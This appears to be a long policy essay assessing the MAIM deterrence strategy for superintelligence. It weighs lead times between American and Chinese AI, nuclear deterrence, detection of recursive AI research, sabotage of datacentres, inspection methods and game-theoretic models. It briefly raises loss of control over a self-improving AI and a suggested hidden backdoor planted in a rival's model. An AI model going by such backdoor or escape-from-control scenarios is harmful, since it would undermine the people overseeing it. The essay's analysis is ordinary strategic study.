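Hendrycks and colleagues think that a recursion could outpace rivals even if it were not explosive, and that the first mover's advantage might persist "for years—or indefinitely". If the United States started a recursion at ten times the normal pace seven months before China could, it would have made 70 months of ordinary progress, or almost six years' worth, by the time China started. If only ideas sped up, as in the calculation above, it would have made nearly three years' worth. If China then moved at the same pace, the gap would stay that wide until the American project ran into limits. China might not keep up, because the West has what Hendrycks and colleagues call a decisive advantage in AI chips, and a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of its AI.

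Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. The leading developers increasingly used AI in their own research during those years, but this did not permanently widen their lead.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect no large gap in power if progress remains this gradual. They add that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter defending the original paper replied that theft is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. This makes sense if the thief fears only domination, but if it also fears losing control of AI, theft may make matters worse because two governments would then be rushing to improve a dangerous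 system.

Estimates of the gap vary with how it is measured. According to Epoch AI, the best models with openly published weights, many of which are Chinese, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, however, eight points would take almost seven months. Part of the reason for such differences is that companies release models in steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that the answer depends on whether one compares a lagging model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in performance, but this figure does not show how long China would need to close the gap.

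All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A company in the middle of a recursion would probably keep its best model private, so its real lead could grow for months without appearing in the comparisons. A project aimed at a strategic monopoly would not publish its weights either. The public record shows that ordinary commercial leads are short, but a secret project with far more chips might keep its lead for longer.

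### From better AI to working weapons

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work. Its weapons might include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and much better drones. At the higher level, "strategic monopoly", the state can also neutralize those deterrents. Superintelligence might also invent weapons nobody has thought of, according to the paper.

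*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a state that has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Superior weapons helped Hernán Cortés conquer Mexico, but he also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves raise one of the best objections to the claim that superintelligence would quickly give one state a decisive advantage. In their chapter on competitiveness, they note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany made better use of it in the Second. They also accept that superintelligence might design a comprehensive missile defence, but that the speed of construction would still depend on a country's existing industry. A laboratory breakthrough would then be worth much less to a country that could not build the resulting designs.

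RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) bases a national strategy on the expectation of an "AI diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies and institutions. Many people in American national security instead expect a sprint to a clear finish line, which the first country to produce artificial general intelligence will cross within a few years. If the report is right, China could have the second-best model and still do better, provided its factories, hospitals and armed forces used AI more. But the marathon could be short. If AI took over much of the work of designing factories and training their staff, adoption that would have taken ten years might take three.

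Another reason for delay comes from the economists Cunningham and colleagues, who distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so an AI can try thousands. Testing a new submarine detector takes longer, because somebody has to build it and take it to sea. A recursion might therefore produce a superb AI researcher well before it produces a superb weapons engineer.

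Cyberweapons are the main exception. They need no factory, and an attacker can copy them at almost no cost, so better AI could produce better weapons within days. If the third claim is true of anything, it is probably true of them. But a cyberattack may disable its target only temporarily, and an attacker who wants more than disruption has to follow up with soldiers or missiles.

### Submarines, mobile missiles and missile defence

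To defeat a nuclear deterrent, a state must either destroy the other side's weapons before they are used or stop nearly all of them from arriving. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will make either possible. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might reveal submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locate mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. Fearon considers these possibilities and a cyberattack on nuclear command systems, and thinks a worried state would have many ways to respond.

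| AI breakthrough | What it would threaten | How a rival could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent ocean | Missile submarines | Station them in lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai; hide weapons on the seabed |
| Tracking of mobile launchers | Missiles on trucks | Build decoys and other means of deception |
| Near-perfect missile defence | Missiles in flight | Use missiles that change course; send bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them in |
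| Cyberattack on command systems | Orders to launch | Disconnect the systems from outside networks; use random codes on paper |

An attacker would need almost everything to work at once. Suppose a country has 100 separate submarines, launchers, aircraft and storage sites, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%, and a single survivor could destroy a city. At 99.9% each, the chance rises to 90%, but that leaves a one in ten chance of losing a city or more. The attacker also couldn't be confident in these numbers, because it can't rehearse the attack against a real enemy. Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate the attack's chance of success.

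Mobile launchers can also move after the attacker fires. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and by then a launcher truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it started, an area of roughly 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker must keep tracking the truck and redirect the missile in flight, and do the same for every decoy it cannot rule out.

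Some experts are less confident that these weapons will survive. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. They used North Korea's mobile launchers as an example, though a small country with few roads is a much easier target than Russia or China. AI that combined images from satellites, radar and drones would presumably extend this trend.

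Fearon relies partly on a book by the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many signals into a reliable picture of every weapon may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. Geist also thinks defenders can make the task much harder with decoys and AI-assisted deception. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same book for one of the superweapons they describe, a "fog of war machine" that hides a state's intentions and capabilities behind elaborate deceptions. But such a machine would also help a weaker state hide its missiles, and according to Fearon, the book concludes that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible.

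Wildeford and Delaney agree that nuclear states could probably protect their forces well enough to retaliate. If so, a huge lead in AI would have a limited effect on the most important disputes. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the dispute. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make the country very dangerous to invade.

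His case has two weak points. First, a state needs time to respond, and he accepts that delays matter. Disconnecting a command system may be fairly quick, but designing and building an underwater drone takes years. Second, he cannot show what an intelligence far beyond ours would be unable to do. He answers that if one may imagine any ability that physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all such research everywhere. This is a good reason not to base policy on every ability one can imagine, but it does not prove that superintelligence could never give one state a decisive advantage.

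The responses would be dangerous too. Bombs hidden in foreign cities or on the seabed would be harder to guard than missiles in silos, and an accident with one could start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, points out that governments may act on what they believe about a weapon, whether or not it works. A Chinese leader who thought the United States was about to neutralize China's deterrent could order an attack even if that belief was wrong. This is one reason it matters how governments learn of the danger.

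### If the advantage is large but temporary

So far the evidence supports a large but temporary advantage better than permanent dominance. Suppose the leading state has far better cyberweapons and drones than anyone else for two years, while nuclear deterrents still work. It could not safely invade China or the United States, but it might prevail in a smaller dispute. Fearon thinks that early users of military AI could seize or defend marginal territory, and that China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such losses would be serious for the rival, but far less serious than losing its independence.

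The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, but this did not let it dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948, a year before its first nuclear test. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union caught up through espionage and a crash programme. This is an imperfect precedent for superintelligence because the United States had few bombs at first, but it shows that a state can survive a rival's temporary lead in a revolutionary weapon.

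A temporary advantage would favour the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. A rival that is seven months behind only has to delay the leading project by about seven months, perhaps with repeated cyberattacks, and does not have to stop it permanently. Missile strikes would be harder to justify, since a government that can expect to catch up has less reason to risk nuclear war.

A temporary advantage can also make a crisis more dangerous. A leader who expects to lose the advantage in two years has a reason to press demands at once, and a rival has a reason to act before it arrives. If both governments are wrong about how long it will last, they may take risks over a lead that would have disappeared anyway.

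The fear of losing control depends on much less of the argument. A recursion, in which AI improves AI, could produce a system that nobody can direct even if China were only a month behind, the factories were slow and every submarine remained hidden. If domination is no longer a mortal threat, a rival's decision about sabotage, like an ally's, depends mainly on how likely it thinks the builder is to lose control.

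## Could rivals detect a dangerous project and stop it in time?

To stop a project that it fears could lead to domination or loss of control, a rival must find the project, recognise what it is and disable it before it succeeds. The damage also has to last. In the inequality for sabotage, *s*, the chance that sabotage works, depends on all of these conditions. Government analysts have an easier task in nuclear deterrence, because satellites detect a missile launch within minutes and a missile is clearly a weapon.

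### Finding the project

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that governments could easily misjudge a rival's progress, because the things they can count most easily are a poor guide to it. Satellites can find large datacentres and trade records help to count chips, but neither reveals a better algorithm or a more efficient way of using data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less on it than American companies spent on their best models, and gave part of the credit to its algorithms. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

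DeepSeek's R1 model is good evidence that analysts can be surprised, but weaker evidence that they would miss a superintelligence project. DeepSeek was still catching up with American models, and using thousands of AIs to do AI research in a recursive loop would take far more chips than R1 did. On the other hand, DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 two months earlier, and officials who overlook a publicized project may do worse with a secret one.

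Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts, which would leave little time between the first signs of a breakthrough and its use. The work is also scattered across at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, by his count, and more in Europe, and some laboratories have several sites. China can probably watch Western laboratories more easily than the West can watch Chinese ones, because Western security is lax and Chinese laboratories have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. But Chinese companies publish many of their models.

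Spying can itself provoke a rival. Files that show how close a laboratory is to building superintelligence may also help a thief build it, so the victim cannot tell whether a spy came to monitor the project or to copy it. A government might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. A rival that discovered the deception would have less reason to believe accurate reassurances later.

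A false alarm and a missed warning would both do great harm. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence and sabotages it. In his example of a missed warning, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, and China gets superintelligence first.

False alarms could be common even if the spies were good. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that a rival is running a secret recursion, and that an intelligence service would detect a real one 90% of the time but mistake harmless activity for one 5% of the time. In 10,000 such months, it would detect 90 recursions and raise 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. If a second, independent source of the same quality confirmed an alarm, the chance that it was real would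 rise to about 77%. But confirmation takes time, and a government that requires it will miss more real cases.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger, like the others, on the AI race rather than on MAIM. Even if they are right, that doesn't mean MAIM can work when rivals have trouble detecting each other's projects. A government that expects to hide its project has little to fear from a threat that applies only to projects rivals discover.

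A rival with accurate information about a project might still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, but notes that influential people there are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Projects may also become easier to hide as training gets cheaper. One of Delaney's readers calculated that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $4 million in five years.

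### Recognising the red line

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis sets three tests for a red line. A state must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to monitor the line, and they must be able to say clearly where it is. Hendrycks has proposed drawing a line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

Abecassis doubts that rivals could monitor this line. AI improves in broad ways, so a model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be a better AI researcher, even if nobody intended it. Even developers cannot reliably predict, for instance, how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A finished model can also become much more capable with further training, or with software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A company might therefore start a recursion without building a datacentre,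 training a new model from scratch, or doing anything else visible from outside.

Laboratory practice in 2026 makes the line harder to draw. A recursion is supposed to be fully autonomous, but Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code under human direction, and a laboratory can hand over the remaining tasks to AI one at a time. Critics call this "salami slicing", because no single step seems to justify an attack.

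A simple calculation shows how much a laboratory could gain without crossing the line. Suppose AI does its part of the research 100 times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at normal speed. If *h* is the share of the original work that people keep, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/100}.$$

If AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people would, research goes about nine times as fast when people keep 10% of the work, 17 times as fast when they keep 5%, and 100 times as fast when they keep none. A laboratory could therefore come close to the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues while truthfully denying that its research was fully autonomous. The proposed line at full autonomy still marks an important change, because most of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last few human tasks. But only people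 inside the laboratory, or inspectors, could see when a project crossed that line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold. Laws likewise restrain people despite using undefined words such as "reasonable". Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

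These examples show that a government can be deterred without knowing where the line is. But the other side would notice a blackout or a jet on radar, and it might not notice a recursion. The United States could also retaliate for a blackout weeks later, while a rival that discovers a recursion only after it has succeeded may be unable to do anything. Detecting a violation is therefore a bigger problem for MAIM than defining one precisely. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, including "AGI", are too vague to be useful, and want governments to clarify the rest through regular talks.

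### Acting in time

Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could plausibly move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja interpret this as a claim that the recursion could finish in days or weeks. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to respond.

Whether a rival can stop a recursion in time depends on how quickly the rival can move. Suppose its spies need two months to find and confirm the recursion, its leaders need another month to decide what to do, and each step of escalation takes a month to try. If the recursion lasts a year, the rival has nine months in which to start with quiet sabotage and increase the pressure. If it lasts four months, there is time for only one attempt, and leaders will be tempted to choose the most destructive option. Even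 a recursion that lasts a few months could therefore undermine MAIM, by leaving no time for the gradual escalation that is supposed to keep the standoff from becoming a war.

The evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself in 2026 favours Hendrycks and Khoja's longer estimate, but that evidence comes from AI that still needed human direction. If a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, their fallback is for governments to enforce earlier red lines with a wider margin, which inspections could help them do. Abecassis would start with those earlier lines.

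Hackers can save time by breaking into a laboratory's systems early, perhaps years before anyone orders them to do damage. But they can lose this access when the victim updates its software. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that a leading project could use so many AIs to fix its own bugs that it would resist even a superpower's hackers. If other kinds of sabotage also failed, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

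Missiles would be an especially risky choice for China. Delaney points out that China seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could recognise in flight as non-nuclear. An American president might have half an hour to decide whether the weapons approaching a datacentre in Texas were the start of a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

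### How long sabotage lasts

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the most famous case of covert sabotage by software. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Obama administration officials reportedly thought it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but Ivanka Barzashka, an analyst who studied international inspectors' data, argued in 2013 that there was little sign of a lasting setback.

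The American bombing of June 2025 did much more visible damage, but estimates of the delay varied just as widely. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said a week later that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Only Grossi was independent of the governments involved, and he had no inspectors at the bombed sites at the time. By the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

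A delay of several months could matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. But AI developers can recover faster than Iran could. If sabotage destroyed 11% of the chips in a cluster, a training run planned for 100 days would take about 112. Tampering with the training may achieve even less, since developers track a model's performance closely and save copies of it during training. If they notice the damage after two weeks, they can return to a copy from before the attack and lose about two weeks of work.

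Abecassis has seen a similar result in tabletop exercises where participants play the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development altogether, though he calls the sample limited. The players were also guessing at the effects of weapons that nobody has used against a leading AI laboratory.

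Delaney suggests a subtler kind of sabotage that might last longer. China could insert a hidden backdoor into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then be afraid to use the model, even if every datacentre still worked. This would do more to prevent domination than to prevent loss of control, since the laboratory could continue its research.

### The attacks on Amazon's datacentres

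On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. This was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to the Uptime Institute, a datacentre research firm cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. Each zone has its own power and cooling so that the others can take over if one fails, but Amazon did not design the system to keep working after losing two at once. Several large banks and a ride-hailing company reported disruption.

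Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites show how vulnerable large datacentres are. *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (WTOP News, 2026) explains that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders and offer no defence against missiles. But the strikes are little evidence of whether China would attack an American laboratory. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project; its Revolutionary Guard claimed to have chosen the Bahrain site because AWS handled work for the American armed forces there. Iran was also already under attack by the United States and Israel, so it had less to lose than a country at peace would.

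The damage lasted more than six months, much longer than the days or weeks that one sceptic on LessWrong expected from a cyberattack. Another AWS site in Bahrain was hit in April, and in July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed a datacentre there, Tom's Hardware reported. In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Its Bahrain region was also still offline.

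Most of the world hardly noticed, however, because Amazon could direct its customers to other regions. A leading AI developer with several sites could also shift work between them, though replacing a cluster of tens of thousands of chips would be harder than moving a bank's website. To stop the developer, an attacker would probably have to hit several sites in quick succession.

The Gulf states have kept building since the strikes. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work has generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects, despite higher insurance costs and new Iranian threats. The Emirates is considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, putting datacentres underground. If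 governments elsewhere react the same way, each attack will make the next one harder, and MAIM will lose some of the mutual vulnerability it relies on.

### What a strike can do once copies exist

A missile can destroy chips and buildings, but a trained model is a file, and its owner will almost certainly keep a copy somewhere else. A strike would mainly reduce the number of copies the owner can run. Suppose a recursion uses 10,000 copies of an AI researcher and a strike destroys 90% of the chips, leaving enough for 1,000. If research speed grows with the cube root of the workforce, as the previous section's cautious calculation assumes, research speed would fall by only about 54%. The real loss would be larger because experiments also need chips, but the project could continue.

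A strike is most useful before anyone has trained a model that can develop more capable AI without human help, but that is also when evidence of the danger is weakest. If a government waits for proof, it may be too late to destroy the model, even if it can still destroy the datacentre.

Theft complicates the decision further. If China stole an American model and then bombed the datacentres that run it, China would delay the United States while keeping its own copy. Washington would have good reason to see this as a bid for the lead, even if Beijing called it self-defence. But Delaney observes that a state able to keep stealing models well into a recursion may see no need to attack.

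For a government that fears loss of control, each additional state with a copy of the model is another project to stop. If three states have the model and an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each one's project, the chance of disabling all three is only 51%. Once a model is published, the government could not recall it. Yet Hendrycks suggests stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, and Delaney suggests the same to those who favour MAIM, even though weaker security would make models easier to steal.

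### Delaney's estimate

Wildeford and Delaney doubt in their joint essay that sabotage would work, but they give no probabilities. Delaney gave some in his own review of the debate in December 2025. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gave a 60% chance that China, if it does expect this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen.

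The figure is a personal estimate of the chance that threats or sabotage will slow AI by at least six months, "and quite possibly much longer". That is a more modest outcome than the success of MAIM. Delaney treats it as a further question whether the standoff would then last for years or some state would try to build superintelligence in secret.

His readers disagreed in both directions. One thought low-level sabotage, such as hacking, was very likely, and put the chance of a regime based on it at about 60%. He or she gave only a 20% chance that China would escalate to direct strikes, which lowers the estimate for a regime that includes strikes to about 13%, and expected sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. Another reader was much more sceptical that Chinese leaders would feel threatened, because their technology companies could always assure them that China was only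 a little behind.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

Delaney thinks a lasting standoff depends crucially on verification. Some of the simpler verification methods are close to practical use. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had developed optional software that uses signal timing to check a chip's location. But smugglers are unlikely to install it, and a chip's location doesn't reveal what the chip is being used for.

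In 2023, computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers were secretly doing forbidden training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training and see whether they got the same result. They would only need to examine a random sample of chips. If a developer used 1% of its chips for forbidden training, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

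This method suits a limit on large training runs better than a ban on recursion. Much of a recursion would be trained AIs writing code and running small experiments. Even if inspectors confirmed exactly what the chips had calculated, they might still have to decide whether a human had been in charge. They could sample only the chips they knew about, so they would miss a hidden datacentre unless spies or sales records revealed it.

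Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that recent work on verification gave "an early yet promising picture". Arnold was more worried than they were about relying on inspection tools that did not yet exist and might arrive too late. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on such tools, which suggests they thought much remained to be done.

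## Would the threat of sabotage deter a state or push it to race?

A rival that can find and disable a project in time must still convince the other government that starting one isn't worth the risk. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would do this. They write that halting one's own AI development has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the state loses its programme either way. A government that expects to end up with nothing if it complies might as well go ahead and hope to escape sabotage.

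Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that defies the threat of sabotage may lose only the project it would have given up by complying, so the threat may not deter it. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem because a country can avoid retaliation against its cities by not attacking.

### The cost of defiance and the cost of obedience

A simple model makes the objection exact, with numbers that serve only as an illustration. Let *W* be what a government gains if it wins the race and keeps control, *C* what it loses if it loses control, and *p* the chance that it loses control. (Both *p* and *C* stood for other things in the inequality that introduced deterrence.) If nobody interferes, the race is worth

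$$V = (1-p)W - pC.$$

A successful attack costs the government *m*, and abstaining costs it *d*. If it expects a successful attack with probability *a*, racing is worth (1 − *a*)*V* − *am* and abstaining is worth −*d*. The threat deters only when

$$(1-a)V - am < -d, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a > \frac{V+d}{V+m}.$$

If *W* is 100, *C* is 1,000 and *p* is 5%, then *V* is 95 − 50 = 45.

| Cost of a successful attack (*m*) | Cost of abstaining (*d*) | Chance of attack needed to deter |
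|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 82% |
| 10 | 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | Out of reach |
| 55 | 10 | 55% |

The third row is the case Rehman and colleagues describe. When *m* equals *d*, even a certain attack only makes the government indifferent, for any positive value of *V*. If they are right that the two costs are equal, their objection does not depend on superintelligence being a great prize.

The fourth row corresponds to the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. They expect a determined state to spend heavily on protection even if no attack comes, and rivals to escalate if their first attacks fail. They think that in practice no state would bid for dominance "at all costs" if it anticipated this escalation. Blocking its supply of chips, for instance, would hurt a state much more than the loss of one project.

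But a harsher threat may be harder to believe. The more an attack hurts, the more likely the victim is to retaliate, and the less willing the attacker's leaders will be to order it. Suppose a government expects a mild attack (*m* = 10) with 80% probability, but a harsh one (*m* = 55) with only 50%. If it would lose 10 by abstaining, neither threat deters it. Delaney's estimates from the previous section imply a 42% chance that China will both fear American superintelligence and carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. This is below every threshold in the table. Delaney still thinks the United States would probably back down, which in the model means that *m* is far above 55.

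The other way to answer the objection is to make *d* smaller. Rehman and colleagues assume that a state which obeys loses its programme, but MAIM's red line is at fully automated AI research. A state that stays below the line can keep its datacentres, sell AI services and use AI in its armed forces, while a state that crosses it may lose all of these. This answer works well for that red line, but less well for the earlier lines that Abecassis prefers, such as limits on chips, because they take away much more ordinary AI. Earlier lines are easier to monitor, but they bring *d* closer to *m*, which strengthens the equal-cost objection.

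The government's view of its own project matters as much as the attack. If officials think the chance of losing control is 8% instead of 5%, *V* falls from 45 to 12. With *m* at 10 and *d* at 0, the threshold then falls from 82% to 55%. If officials still believed the chance was 5%, rivals would have to raise *m* from 10 to 37.5 to bring the threshold down to 55%. Above about 9%, *V* is negative, and a government that loses nothing by abstaining would abstain without any threat. A larger *W* raises all these thresholds.

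### Delays, rivals and false alarms

In the model, an attack ends the project, but most sabotage only delays AI development. If the attacked state can rebuild and still expects a quarter of the original value, it gains 11.25 from the later attempt and loses 10 from the damage. That leaves it slightly better off than if it had abstained and lost nothing, so even a certain attack would not deter it. The state would lose far more from a delay that let a rival finish first.

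The model also treats the loss from abstaining as fixed, but it depends on what the rival does. Suppose a government thinks that abstaining gives its rival a 20% chance of winning and dominating it, a loss of 100. The expected loss from abstaining is then 20, twice the loss from the mild attack, so the threat of that attack cannot deter it. It may still abstain if it believes that it could stop the rival's project too. Sabotage in MAIM has to be mutual because a state that cannot sabotage its rival has a strong reason to continue its own project.

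Deterrence also weakens when rivals might attack a state that has no superintelligence project. A state is less likely to abstain if it might be attacked anyway, and such mistakes are likely because a recursion is hard to tell from a large cloud service. In the table's fourth row, a 20% chance of a mistaken attack raises an abstaining state's expected loss from 10 to 19, so rivals must be at least 64% likely to stop a real project, up from 55%. A reputation for sparing states that abstain therefore helps rivals as much as a reputation for ruthlessness.

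### Reasons to strike first

When each side can disable the other's project, each may attack because it fears that the other is about to. For example, a state might expect to lose 20 units if it strikes first, mostly from retaliation, and 50 if it waits and is attacked. It should then wait as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 40%. Two such states that each put the chance at 30% will leave each other alone. But if one finds foreign hackers in its power grid, raises its estimate to 45% and prepares to strike, the other will see the preparations and raise its own estimate above 40%. Both are then ready to attack, even though neither's goals have changed.

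The danger depends on how much an attacker gains by going first. A nuclear first strike is tempting when it can destroy the weapons the victim would use to retaliate. A strike on a datacentre leaves the victim's submarines, missiles and most of its hackers untouched, so the advantage of going first should be smaller. That advantage may grow, though, if armies come to depend more on their datacentres, because a strike would then do more to disarm the victim. Hackers who might soon lose access to a rival's network also have a reason to attack early.

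A deadline also puts pressure on states to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that any attack has to come before the rival has superintelligence, because deterrence would no longer work against a rival with a decisive advantage. They think a state might gamble on a limited attack with hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. In their view, non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because leaders may expect no full-scale retaliation. The milder options on MAIM's escalation ladder have the same drawback, because leaders may be more willing to use them.

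Simulations give some support to the fear of escalation. Katzke and Futerman cite Intelligence Rising, a war game whose players act as governments and AI companies, in which states that were losing the race often ended up in direct military conflict. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the game in 2024, drawing on what its facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. They expect a state that is behind to feel justified in attacking unless a treaty protects its autonomy after the leader deploys its AI. In the exercises that Abecassis watched, players also attacked projects they feared, but the two sides often limited themselves to covert sabotage and both projects continued. Neither set of games shows how a president would behave, because the players don't face the consequences of a real war.

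### Hiding, hardening and hurrying

A state that wants to race can also make an attack less likely to succeed. If a government faces the harsh attack in the table and puts the attack's chance of success at 60%, racing is worth −15 and abstaining −10, so the threat deters it. If secrecy can cut that chance to 40%, racing is worth 5, and the government would be willing to spend up to 15 on secrecy.

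A harsher threat makes secrecy more valuable. Each percentage point by which the government lowers the chance of an attack is worth (*V* + *m*)/100 to it, which is 0.55 when *m* is 10 and 1 when *m* is 55. Raising *m* from 10 to 55 therefore answers the equal-cost objection but also nearly doubles the value of secrecy.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a government could hide a superintelligence project for long. China could monitor American energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and secrets leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project. They also see a dilemma in trying to keep everything secret. The United States gains much less from the race if spies can steal the research and help rivals keep pace, but rivals who can't steal it may see no way to keep up and turn to force. Strict security has other drawbacks, since intense surveillance may put off the best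 researchers, and putting everything in one well-guarded place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The dilemma facing MAIM's proponents gives them a reason to tolerate some espionage, but stolen research does not reassure a government that fears humans will lose control of AI.

Hardening can make a government more patient. In the first-strike example, a state that would lose only 25 by waiting, instead of 50, would wait until it thought an attack was 80% likely. Frelinger and Mueller want resilience to have this kind of calming effect. But the same protection could also shield a recursion from sabotage. Resilience and MAIM are compatible only if states can protect hospitals, power grids and military networks and are willing to leave their largest research clusters exposed, even though these house their most valuable projects.

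Threats can also make a state hurry. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends a larger capacity for cyberattacks, which would take time to build and be hard to keep secret. Suppose a Chinese government estimates that the United States has a 30% chance of stopping its project now, but will have a 70% chance in three years. With *V* at 45, *m* at 55 and *d* at 10, racing now is worth 15, while racing in three years is worth −25. The full capacity would deter China, but learning that it is being built gives China a reason to start early. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on inspections before they expand their capacity to attack, though Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would agree without pressure.

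### Does restraint have a stable equilibrium?

The LessWrong critic makes the more sweeping claim in *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can benefit by deviating alone. In the critic's model, each state can develop AI in a moderate, controlled way, pursue superintelligence aggressively, or attack the rival's project. Whoever wins the race may receive an infinite payoff, the "jackpot", so the critic concludes that aggressive pursuit always beats controlled development.

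These claims are inconsistent. If racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, then both states racing is a Nash equilibrium, though a terrible one. John Nash also proved in 1950 that any game with finitely many players and options, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium, although the players may have to choose at random. The critic seems to be worried that restraint is not an equilibrium, which is a more reasonable claim.

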